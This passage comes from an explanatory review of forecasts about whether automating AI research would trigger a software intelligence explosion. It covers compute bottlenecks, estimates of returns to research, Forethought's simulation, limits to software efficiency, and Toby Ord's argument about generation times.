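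This reply works when better judgement in one task can make up for slowness in another, but not when every route to a better system includes the same slow task. For example, a company that needs lawyers to grade legal advice cannot replace them with a cleverer experiment on model design. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease that particular problem.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before full automation. AI research consists of many tasks that complement each other, so abundant AI labour on some of them does little to make up for scarce human labour on the rest. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. So a company could have millions of AI coders and still progress slowly if people had to choose every experiment.

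By definition, full automation leaves no tasks that only people can do. Amdahl's law therefore matters most for the superhuman coder, and the multiplier of 5 already accounts for it, since coding itself becomes about 100 times as fast. After that stage, the supply of chips and anything that takes a fixed amount of time still limit the company.

### Can more thought replace experiments?

The *elasticity of substitution* between labour and experiment compute determines whether a fixed supply of chips caps the multiplier. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs a company uses when their relative price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and enough labour can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, they are complements and progress approaches a ceiling however much labour the company adds.

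Forethought's formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Ho and Whitfill object that models of this kind allow a company with unlimited researchers to make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though the company would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

A more general formula lets the elasticity vary. With L for labour, K for experiment compute and equal weight on each, the speed of progress is:

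**Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Here ρ = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, Y cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). The third column of this table applies the formula to Forethought's company. With the same allowance for duplicated work, 900 times the labour counts as 231 times.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | Multiplier at Forethought's company | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
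|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 10.5 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | none |

Epoch AI has argued that the ceiling could be low. It cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and says that a similar figure for AI research would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and says economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

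Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, so applying them to a change of several orders of magnitude is a very large extrapolation. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production around whichever input has become cheaper. AI systems that think very quickly might work out how to reorganise their research within weeks.

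Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that algorithms had kept improving even though the largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, so the world could run far fewer experiments of that size than a decade earlier.

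He prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases that judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, which is the same kind of evidence as the surveys. Across this range of ρ, the multiplier at Forethought's company varies from 7.5 to 15. The choice of ρ matters much more later, when the amount of AI labour has grown further.

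Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

### What company records suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute can replace labour.

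In the first model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, meaning that a one per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2.58 per cent rise in compute per employee. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on the speed of research.

The second model counts experiments in units of the largest training runs. Computation became cheaper, but those runs grew so much that the price of one large experiment rose faster than wages. This model gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

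The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff figures also include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many of the wages.

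Even the first result is uncertain. The estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 implies that the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is within Davidson's range.

The two models differ in whether they assume researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports an analysis by Barnett (2025) of the new techniques in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers found around half of these techniques using less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that AI companies use by the thousand. A company with abundant AI labour could run an enormous number of experiments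 of that size.

But half of the techniques need not account for half of the benefit. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports research from his team at the University of Chicago showing that the algorithms that most improve capabilities at large scale take the most compute to find and test. Both findings can be true if small experiments produce many modest improvements and large experiments produce the few that matter most. In that case, more labour could speed up the modest improvements more easily than the most important ones.

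### A company with fewer, slower researchers

Another approach is to consider how much progress would slow with less research labour. Forethought describes a thought experiment, which Lifland explored with Ryan Greenblatt, about a frontier company that keeps its chips but has a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking a thirtieth as fast. If its progress would slow enormously, research labour must matter a great deal, and adding labour might speed progress up a lot. Forethought takes this as a reason to expect a big multiplier but does not derive a number from it.

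The inference is only safe if adding labour speeds research up by as much as removing it slows research down. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the smaller company would be 15 times slower and the automated one 15 times faster. With ρ at −0.2, the smaller company would be about 31 times slower, but the automated one would be only 7.5 times faster. The smaller company would have far more chips than its researchers could use, and a shortage of chips would hold back the automated company's much larger research workforce. Someone who is right that losing researchers would be disastrous could therefore still overestimate the benefit of gaining them.

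### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill think forecasters have already got most of what they can from theory and existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the algorithms. A second kind of experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. But testing at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

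Cunningham and colleagues, who consider Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive, suggest randomly varying both labour and compute between teams. AI systems could stand in for human researchers to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. For example, if managers said that doubling the researchers would produce 1.2 times as much progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour would be about 0.26, roughly half of what Forethought assumes for faster workers.

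*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says nobody has publicly established how far frontier research is limited by compute.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests one part of this question by comparing how well AI systems and human experts choose and interpret experiments. In one comparison, Anthropic's AI system Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its highest ordinary setting, but raised the total cost by 53 per cent. If the gain is real, extra thinking can partly replace experiment compute. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference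 or even reduced efficiency.

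## Would the speed-up grow or fade as improvements get harder to find?

Once AI systems do all the research, each improvement speeds up later research by letting the company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. It also slows later research by using up an idea that was relatively easy to find. The speed-up grows if the first effect is larger and fades if the second is.

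*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and if the one after takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and any number of them fit into eight months. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

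Speed here means the pace of software progress compared with recent years, so the growing difficulty of finding improvements lowers it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier leaves out that difficulty, so the multiplier can keep rising while actual progress slows.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this contest in 1995. Models of this type explain how economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially: each further gain took more research than the last. Forethought applies the model to AI software:

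**growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of software)^β**

Research effort combines labour and experiment compute, weighted equally. The exponent λ discounts for duplicated work. At Forethought's value of 0.6, doubling the effort overnight makes software grow only 52 per cent faster. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At 0.25, once software has doubled, the same effort makes it grow 16 per cent more slowly.

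Human researchers can keep software growing at a steady rate only if their effort keeps rising. With these values, effort has to rise by about a third for every doubling of software.

Full automation changes this because better software provides more research labour. Forethought measures software in equivalent copies of the AI system, so each doubling of software also doubles research labour. Compute stays fixed, and labour has half the weight in research effort, so labour's exponent, which Forethought calls p, is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With each doubling of software, the extra labour makes progress 23 per cent faster and the extra difficulty makes it 16 per cent slower, for a net gain in speed of about 3.5 per cent.

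Returns to research, r, is the ratio of the two exponents:

**r = p ÷ β = 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2**

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 because the extra labour then more than makes up for the extra difficulty. The same number says how many times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. The time for each doubling follows from r and p:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

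A feedback loop is therefore not enough to cause acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that chip design has long had such a loop, with better chips powering better tools for designing chips.

Eth and Davidson's examples show how much r can matter. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

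Those examples leave out the discount for parallel work, p, which makes any change in speed more gradual. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes 9 per cent longer than the last when r is 0.7, instead of 35 per cent. When r is 3, each takes 13 per cent less time than the last, instead of 37 per cent. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but p strongly affects how soon anyone would notice.

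The model also assumes that every doubling of cumulative research yields the same number of software doublings until software nears its limits. Eth and Davidson defend this partly by analogy with solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a roughly constant percentage for each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. They admit that production is different from research, and that a mistake about this relationship could overturn their whole analysis.

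The philosopher Toby Ord notes that equations of this kind are the standard way to model feedback loops in physics, engineering and economics. The equations describe smooth change, but AI companies release improvements in steps.

### Reading r from history

Researchers can estimate r before automation because the same relationship should apply to human labour. If software has grown at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and so:

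**r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort**

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional way to predict an intelligence explosion is to compare how fast the quality of algorithms has grown with how fast the research inputs behind it have grown. If quality has grown faster, progress should accelerate once algorithms themselves multiply those inputs.

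As a rough example, Eth and Davidson use a study of many kinds of algorithm, in which efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, so r would be about 4. They advise taking this result with "an especially large grain of salt".

More careful estimates come from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and the research behind it. Central estimates for individual fields differ by more than a factor of four:

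| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI research, but its estimate has a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Even the best historical evidence is therefore consistent with the speed-up either growing or fading.

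The division can also give the wrong answer. Cunningham and colleagues show that it is exact only when software grows at a steady rate. If a company suddenly hires many more researchers, effort rises at once but progress takes time to respond, so r looks too low at first. After a hiring freeze, it looks too high. Progress has been faster since 2024, so recent years are a poor basis for estimating r, even before allowing for help from AI.

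A more serious error is to leave out of the measure of effort another input that was growing, such as the supply of chips. Dividing software growth by staff growth then credits people with improvements that depended on those chips. If research were automated while hardware stayed fixed, only the labour part of research effort would grow.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, shows that the same company records can give very different values of r, depending on whether compute counts as a research input. Its figures correspond to annual growth of about 2.3-fold in staff, 3.7-fold in compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r of 1.3, which would mean that progress accelerates. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, efficiency has grown about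 0.96 times as fast as effort. Labour provides only the remaining third, so the r relevant to automation is about 0.3, which would mean that the speed-up fades rapidly.

Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as a spending-weighted average of growth in human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. This avoids crediting people with all the progress, but companies publish too little about their spending for the weights to be reliable.

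*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that counting researchers, as the usual model does, also implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The paper finds this implausible, so it treats efficiency and capability separately. A high r measured from efficiency alone is little evidence of whether AI systems would acquire the abilities that only the best researchers have.

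### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it in five steps to get its median estimate for the moment of full automation.

| Step | Change | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in image recognition | – | 1.4 | Statistical estimate |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of people |
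| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Hardware stops reaching new scales | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two estimates for image recognition |
| Returns fall before automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Guess about the limits of software |

The first adjustment reflects that a company can use more efficient training to build a more capable system instead of a cheaper one. Forethought assumes such a gain is worth 2 doublings of parallel labour, because small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Neither kind of evidence involves AI systems doing AI research.

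Forethought raises its estimate of r again to account for post-training, partly because some post-training methods let AI systems think faster. But it warns that the gains may soon diminish if the underlying model stays the same.

The two adjustments for hardware have the opposite effect. Forethought makes only a modest reduction for fixed experiment compute. It thinks that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that the number of these researchers could run had not risen in the past either. Eth and Davidson add that small experiments can partly replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

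Forethought also corrects for the easy ideas that researchers may have found at each new scale of hardware. It multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio between two doubling times for image recognition (nine months when performance varies and 16 months when it is held fixed). The correction is at least based on data, but the two estimates also differ in other ways, so hardware may not explain the whole gap.

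The last adjustment assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If software could improve tenfold ten times, r would lose a tenth of its initial value each time. Forethought expects about three tenfold improvements by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2. If there were only two before automation, r would still be about 1.4. Eth and Davidson likewise think acceleration is more likely if automation comes soon.

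The two upward adjustments nearly triple r and the three downward ones reduce it by about 70 per cent, so 1.2 is close to the original measurement mostly because large corrections cancel. The reduction for experiment compute is the most questionable. If compute has half the weight in research, as in Forethought's own simulation, and the number of useful experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers, r should have fallen by half at that step instead of a quarter. With the other steps unchanged, the final estimate would be 0.8. The two hardware adjustments may also partly count the same effect twice, and dropping the second would raise the final estimate to 2.1.

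Forethought allows for such errors by giving r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a 58 per cent chance that it is above 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4 with growing hardware, and between 0.5 and 2 with fixed hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50 per cent. These estimates share an author and much of their evidence, so they do not confirm one another.

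### More optimistic and more sceptical estimates

The inputs to Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* forecast imply values for r, although the forecast does not use it. In the gap that follows full automation, cumulative research rises 2.25-fold, from 15 human-only years to about 34, while the progress multiplier rises tenfold. The multiplier doubles about 2.8 times for each doubling of research. In the growth model, that ratio equals r. In the last gap, r is about 1.7. Both values are well above Forethought's median but within its range. Forethought estimates that its model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median.

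The AI Futures Model, which replaced that forecast, has a ratio analogous to r for research taste alone, m ÷ β. With Lifland's settings from December 2025, it is 0.248 ÷ 0.315, or about 0.8. In the older forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30 per cent less time than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2.1. The forecasters' change of method therefore moved the implied returns from above 1 to below 1. The new figure is not a full estimate of r, because it leaves out the help from extra coding labour and Lifland has since raised his settings for taste.

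According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms, whereas Forethought expects it to last for several factors of ten. They disagree less about acceleration than this suggests, because with Forethought's median inputs, progress stops accelerating once effective compute has risen about 70-fold. Progress stays fast for much longer because it starts from a high multiplier.

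### How far could software improve?

The simulation needs a limit on software progress because the growth model has none. With Forethought's median inputs, the modelled level of software would become infinite in about eleven months if r stayed at 1.2.

Forethought estimates the distance to the limit in two parts, the first of which compares AI training with human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 calculations while becoming an expert, and Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. AI training would then be about 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Both numbers are very uncertain, so Forethought gives a range of 100 to 1 million times.

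The second part is how much better than human learning any software could be. Forethought multiplies seven possible gains:

| Possible gain over human learning | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| More data for a system of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
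| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

The first row has the widest range. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, but someone who takes in one piece of data every second for thirty years gets about 10^9 pieces. Language models learn most efficiently with about twenty pieces of text for each parameter, and if the same rule held for brains, much more data would help a great deal. Forethought acknowledges that brains may follow an entirely different rule.

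The product is between four and fourteen factors of ten, but Forethought lowered the upper end to ten because fourteen seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the two parts gives six to sixteen factors of ten, with a median of eleven. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, that is six to sixteen years of progress.

No researcher has observed an efficiency gain close to that size. The 700-fold gain for GPT-2 is almost three factors of ten, and it measures how cheaply companies can reach an old level of performance, whereas Forethought wants to know how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute. The estimate is a plausible argument that human ability is not the limit, but it provides very little evidence about where the limit is.

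### Working through the simulation

Forethought's median inputs are:

- a software doubling every three months before automation;
- an initial multiplier of 8, from the surveys and formulas for the speed-up;
- an r of 1.2;
- a parallel-labour exponent p of 0.3;
- a limit eleven years of progress away.

Each year of progress counts as two software years, or eight doublings. Three years of progress therefore takes 24 doublings, and the limit is 88 doublings away.

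The first doubling takes 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 months, or about eleven days. To get the second doubling time, the simulation multiplies the first by 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), which is about 0.966. It then lowers r by 1/88 of its starting value and repeats the step. The first 24 doublings take 7.3 months in total.

The speed-up grows slowly and then fades. Software progress reaches about 10.7 times its old pace after nearly five months, when r has fallen to about 1. It is back to 8 times after nine months and down to about 5.4 times by the end of the year. If the speed-up had stayed at 8 times, the 24 doublings would have taken nine months, so acceleration saves less than two months.

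Starting with a different r gives very different results (all arithmetic from the published procedure, with the other inputs at their medians):

| Starting r | Time for three years of progress | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 147 months | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 7.3 months | 4.4 years |
| 2.4 | 3.2 months | 10.3 years |
| Constant multiplier of 8 | 9 months | 4 years |

With r at 0.6, the first year still brings more progress than a recent year did, but after about 15 months software improves more slowly than it did before automation. This can happen because human-led research had growing staff and compute, while the simulated company has a fixed stock of chips and gains only the labour its software provides. The supply of new labour also falls further behind the difficulty of the work over time.

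The limit makes the slowdown worse. If r stayed at 0.6 instead of falling towards zero, three years of progress would take 68 months, less than half the time it takes with the limit. The limit matters less when r starts at 1.2. Moving it from eleven years of progress away to six then increases the time from 7.3 months to 9.3.

The starting value of r matters much more for longer advances. With r starting at 1.2, the first 24 doublings take months, but the last few of the 80 needed for ten years of progress would take longer than recorded history. With r starting at 2.4, all 80 would take less than six months. This difference comes partly from the assumption that r falls by the same amount with every doubling, which Forethought says could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply long before the limit, perhaps because later improvements need huge experiments, or they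 might not fall much until software is close to it.

### What the full simulation gives

Forethought ran the simulation many times, drawing each input from its full range. It found about a 60 per cent chance that three or more years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that ten or more would. The table compares the unrounded results with a much simpler calculation that keeps the initial multiplier constant and ignores r, p and the limit.

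| Outcome | Full simulation | Constant multiplier (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the cases where progress accelerates and the cases where it fades roughly cancel out, so the headline results are almost the same as the range for the initial multiplier would give without any growth model. The multiplier is therefore the first thing to check for anyone who doubts those results. Acceleration matters more for short bursts of progress. It doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months and accounts for all of the chance of ten years of progress in that time.

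The main simulation starts with a lower r to allow for AI's help with research before full automation. A variant models the gradual rise in that help directly, starting with a median r of 1.7 and a median distance to the limit of 14 years of progress. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes, at 59 per cent, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. Forethought attributes the increase mainly to the more generous inputs.

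All these figures assume that compute stays constant and nobody slows the process down, for example to check whether new systems are safe. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in its specific numbers. It is more confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in the recent past, but will not be thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

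### A more general condition

Forethought's r combines several relationships that researchers could measure separately. Cunningham and colleagues begin with a condition that applies to any form of AI research. Acceleration is self-sustaining if a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new discoveries by more than one per cent. The rise in efficiency affects that rate directly, by making the next discovery easier or harder, and indirectly, by making AI systems better at research.

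Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 per cent. If better AI adds another 0.5, the total is 0.9, so efficiency keeps growing but at a falling rate. If better AI adds 0.7, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. In semiconductors, farming and other traditional industries, the direct effect alone is well below 1.

To make the condition easier to measure, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product:

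**return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1**

The speed-up grows if the product of three terms is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The first term, the return to research, is the historical growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of total research effort, including compute. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities improve by 1%, and the third is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. A return to research above 1 therefore does not guarantee acceleration. If it is 1.5 and the other two terms multiply to 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the speed-up fades.

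Forethought's condition is a special case. Its definition of software makes research labour rise one for one with software, and labour has half the weight in research effort, so the product of the last two terms is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The return to research is λ ÷ β = 0.6 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4, and multiplying this by 0.5 gives Forethought's r of 1.2.

The second term is the hardest to measure because it depends on how much a smarter AI system contributes to real research. In a rough calibration from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the product was probably still below 1 but rising. Each term can weaken if people, experiments or data become scarce, so the product could fall again later, and any acceleration might not last.

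*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* independently reaches a similar threshold. It multiplies the possible gain in research productivity from better AI by the fraction that remains after testing, training and deployment, then divides by the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements amplify one another if the resulting ratio is above 1.

The paper also shows why estimates for a single company may be too low. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because the combined ratio is 1.1. This possibility is realistic because AI companies learn from each other's publications, products and former staff, though nobody has measured the size of the effect.

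### Chips and the wider economy

If software progress fades on fixed hardware, better chips could make it accelerate again. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider two more feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and in which AI and robots produce more of them. They estimate an r of about 4 for chip design. They add the r values of the separate loops as a simple approximation, so a software r of 0.8 would not prevent overall acceleration. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent with software and chip design together, and about 90 per cent if chip production is included.

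Davidson and colleagues describe their paper as a rough research note, and these probabilities are informal judgements. They use world population to show how such loops behave. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people produced more food and more ideas for producing it. That acceleration later ended, and they expect any acceleration in AI to end too.

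Revenue creates another feedback loop. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can make progress accelerate even if AI contributes little to algorithms, provided that capabilities raise output enough and companies invest the proceeds. They expect such loops to be slower than the software loop.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the economic loop with feedback between fields of research. For instance, better software could speed up chip research, and better chips could then speed up software research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns in each field.

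In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Infinite growth cannot actually happen, so the six-year date is the point where the model breaks down, not the arrival date of any particular AI system. They find that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Their six years also describe a different process from Forethought's estimate of months, because the economy has to produce the additional chips and equipment.

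## Which steps take calendar time however fast the researchers are?

Suppose an AI company takes 12 months to produce each new model, and the training run takes three of them. If AI systems do everything else 100 times as fast, the other nine months shrink to less than three days, but the training run still takes three months. The cycle then lasts 3.09 months, so new models arrive about 3.9 times as often. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast researchers could not raise this speedup above 4 times.

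These figures are realistic. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, puts a frontier training run at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years. With a two-year gap, the same calculation gives a factor of about 7.5. Shorter training runs would help more. In the 12-month cycle, cutting the run from three months to one would raise the factor from 3.9 to 11, and cutting it to a week would raise it to more than 37.

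The calculation treats research and training as separate steps, though researchers can keep improving the software while a model trains. It also counts models without measuring how much each one improves on the last. Training time limits how often the AI researchers get an upgrade, but faster researchers would probably find more improvements before each run, so each upgrade could be larger.

### Generation time

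Toby Ord calls the time taken by one trip round this loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that forecasters have neglected generation time and that it largely determines how explosive AI progress can become.

The usual growth models treat progress as continuous. Their simplest form is dA/dt = kA^q, where A is the level of AI and k is a constant. If q is 1, A grows exponentially. If q is above 1, which in Forethought's growth model happens exactly when r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, but in these models accelerating growth always leads to such a date.

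Ord shows that this implication comes from the choice of equation. For any rule dA/dt = f(A), the time that A takes to get from its starting level A₀ to infinity is:

**t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity**

If f(A) = A log A, A grows faster than any exponential, but the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at all times. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(eᵗ), a double exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

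Growth might follow this rule if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord later found that Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form in 2003 because it does not reach infinity in a finite time. It is a narrow special case in continuous models, and Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily make growth follow a different form.

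The case becomes the normal one when each generation takes a fixed time. Capability then rises in steps:

**Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)**

With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time in the continuous model. If each step takes one unit, A instead goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is roughly double exponential, but A remains finite after any finite number of steps.

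A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord proves that A does so if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit over successive generations. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit, so A would not reach infinity at a finite date even if each generation multiplied it by 2^A. Times of 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64, so A would reach infinity at a finite date even if each generation added only 1 to it.

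Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools or divide up a task. Better ways of training a new model take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower loops also advance.

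If the first generation takes 13 weeks and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many generations would fit into 130 weeks. If no generation can take less than a week, the company reaches that minimum after about 121 weeks and completes about nine more generations by week 130, instead of an infinite number. If each generation also improves A by the same percentage, growth is exponential once generations reach the one-week minimum. Ord considers it plausible that growth would be exponential at human speed, accelerate as the loop gets faster, become exponential again at machine speed, and finally plateau.

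Forecasters usually estimate finite advances, so Ord's result does not rule out their estimates. If each generation raised effective compute tenfold, three years of progress would take three generations. At three months per generation, that would take nine months, even if the generations never got shorter. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

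The result matters more for interpreting early signs of acceleration. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity. A forecaster who saw only the first three months might conclude that it was heading there. Even doubling times that shrink towards zero are not enough for a measure to reach infinity, because each generation can bring more doublings without taking any less time. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

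Continuous models can still be good approximations when the steps are short. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, and feedback raises the volume in steps of about a tenth of a second, which a smooth curve describes well enough. Steps of three months, the present length of a training run, are harder to ignore. Forethought's median simulation fits three years of progress into 7.3 months, which is only enough time for two complete runs of that length.

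### Working round the training run

Eth and Davidson examine the need to train new models as a possible obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. They describe two ways around it: improving AI without training a new model from scratch, and shortening training runs.

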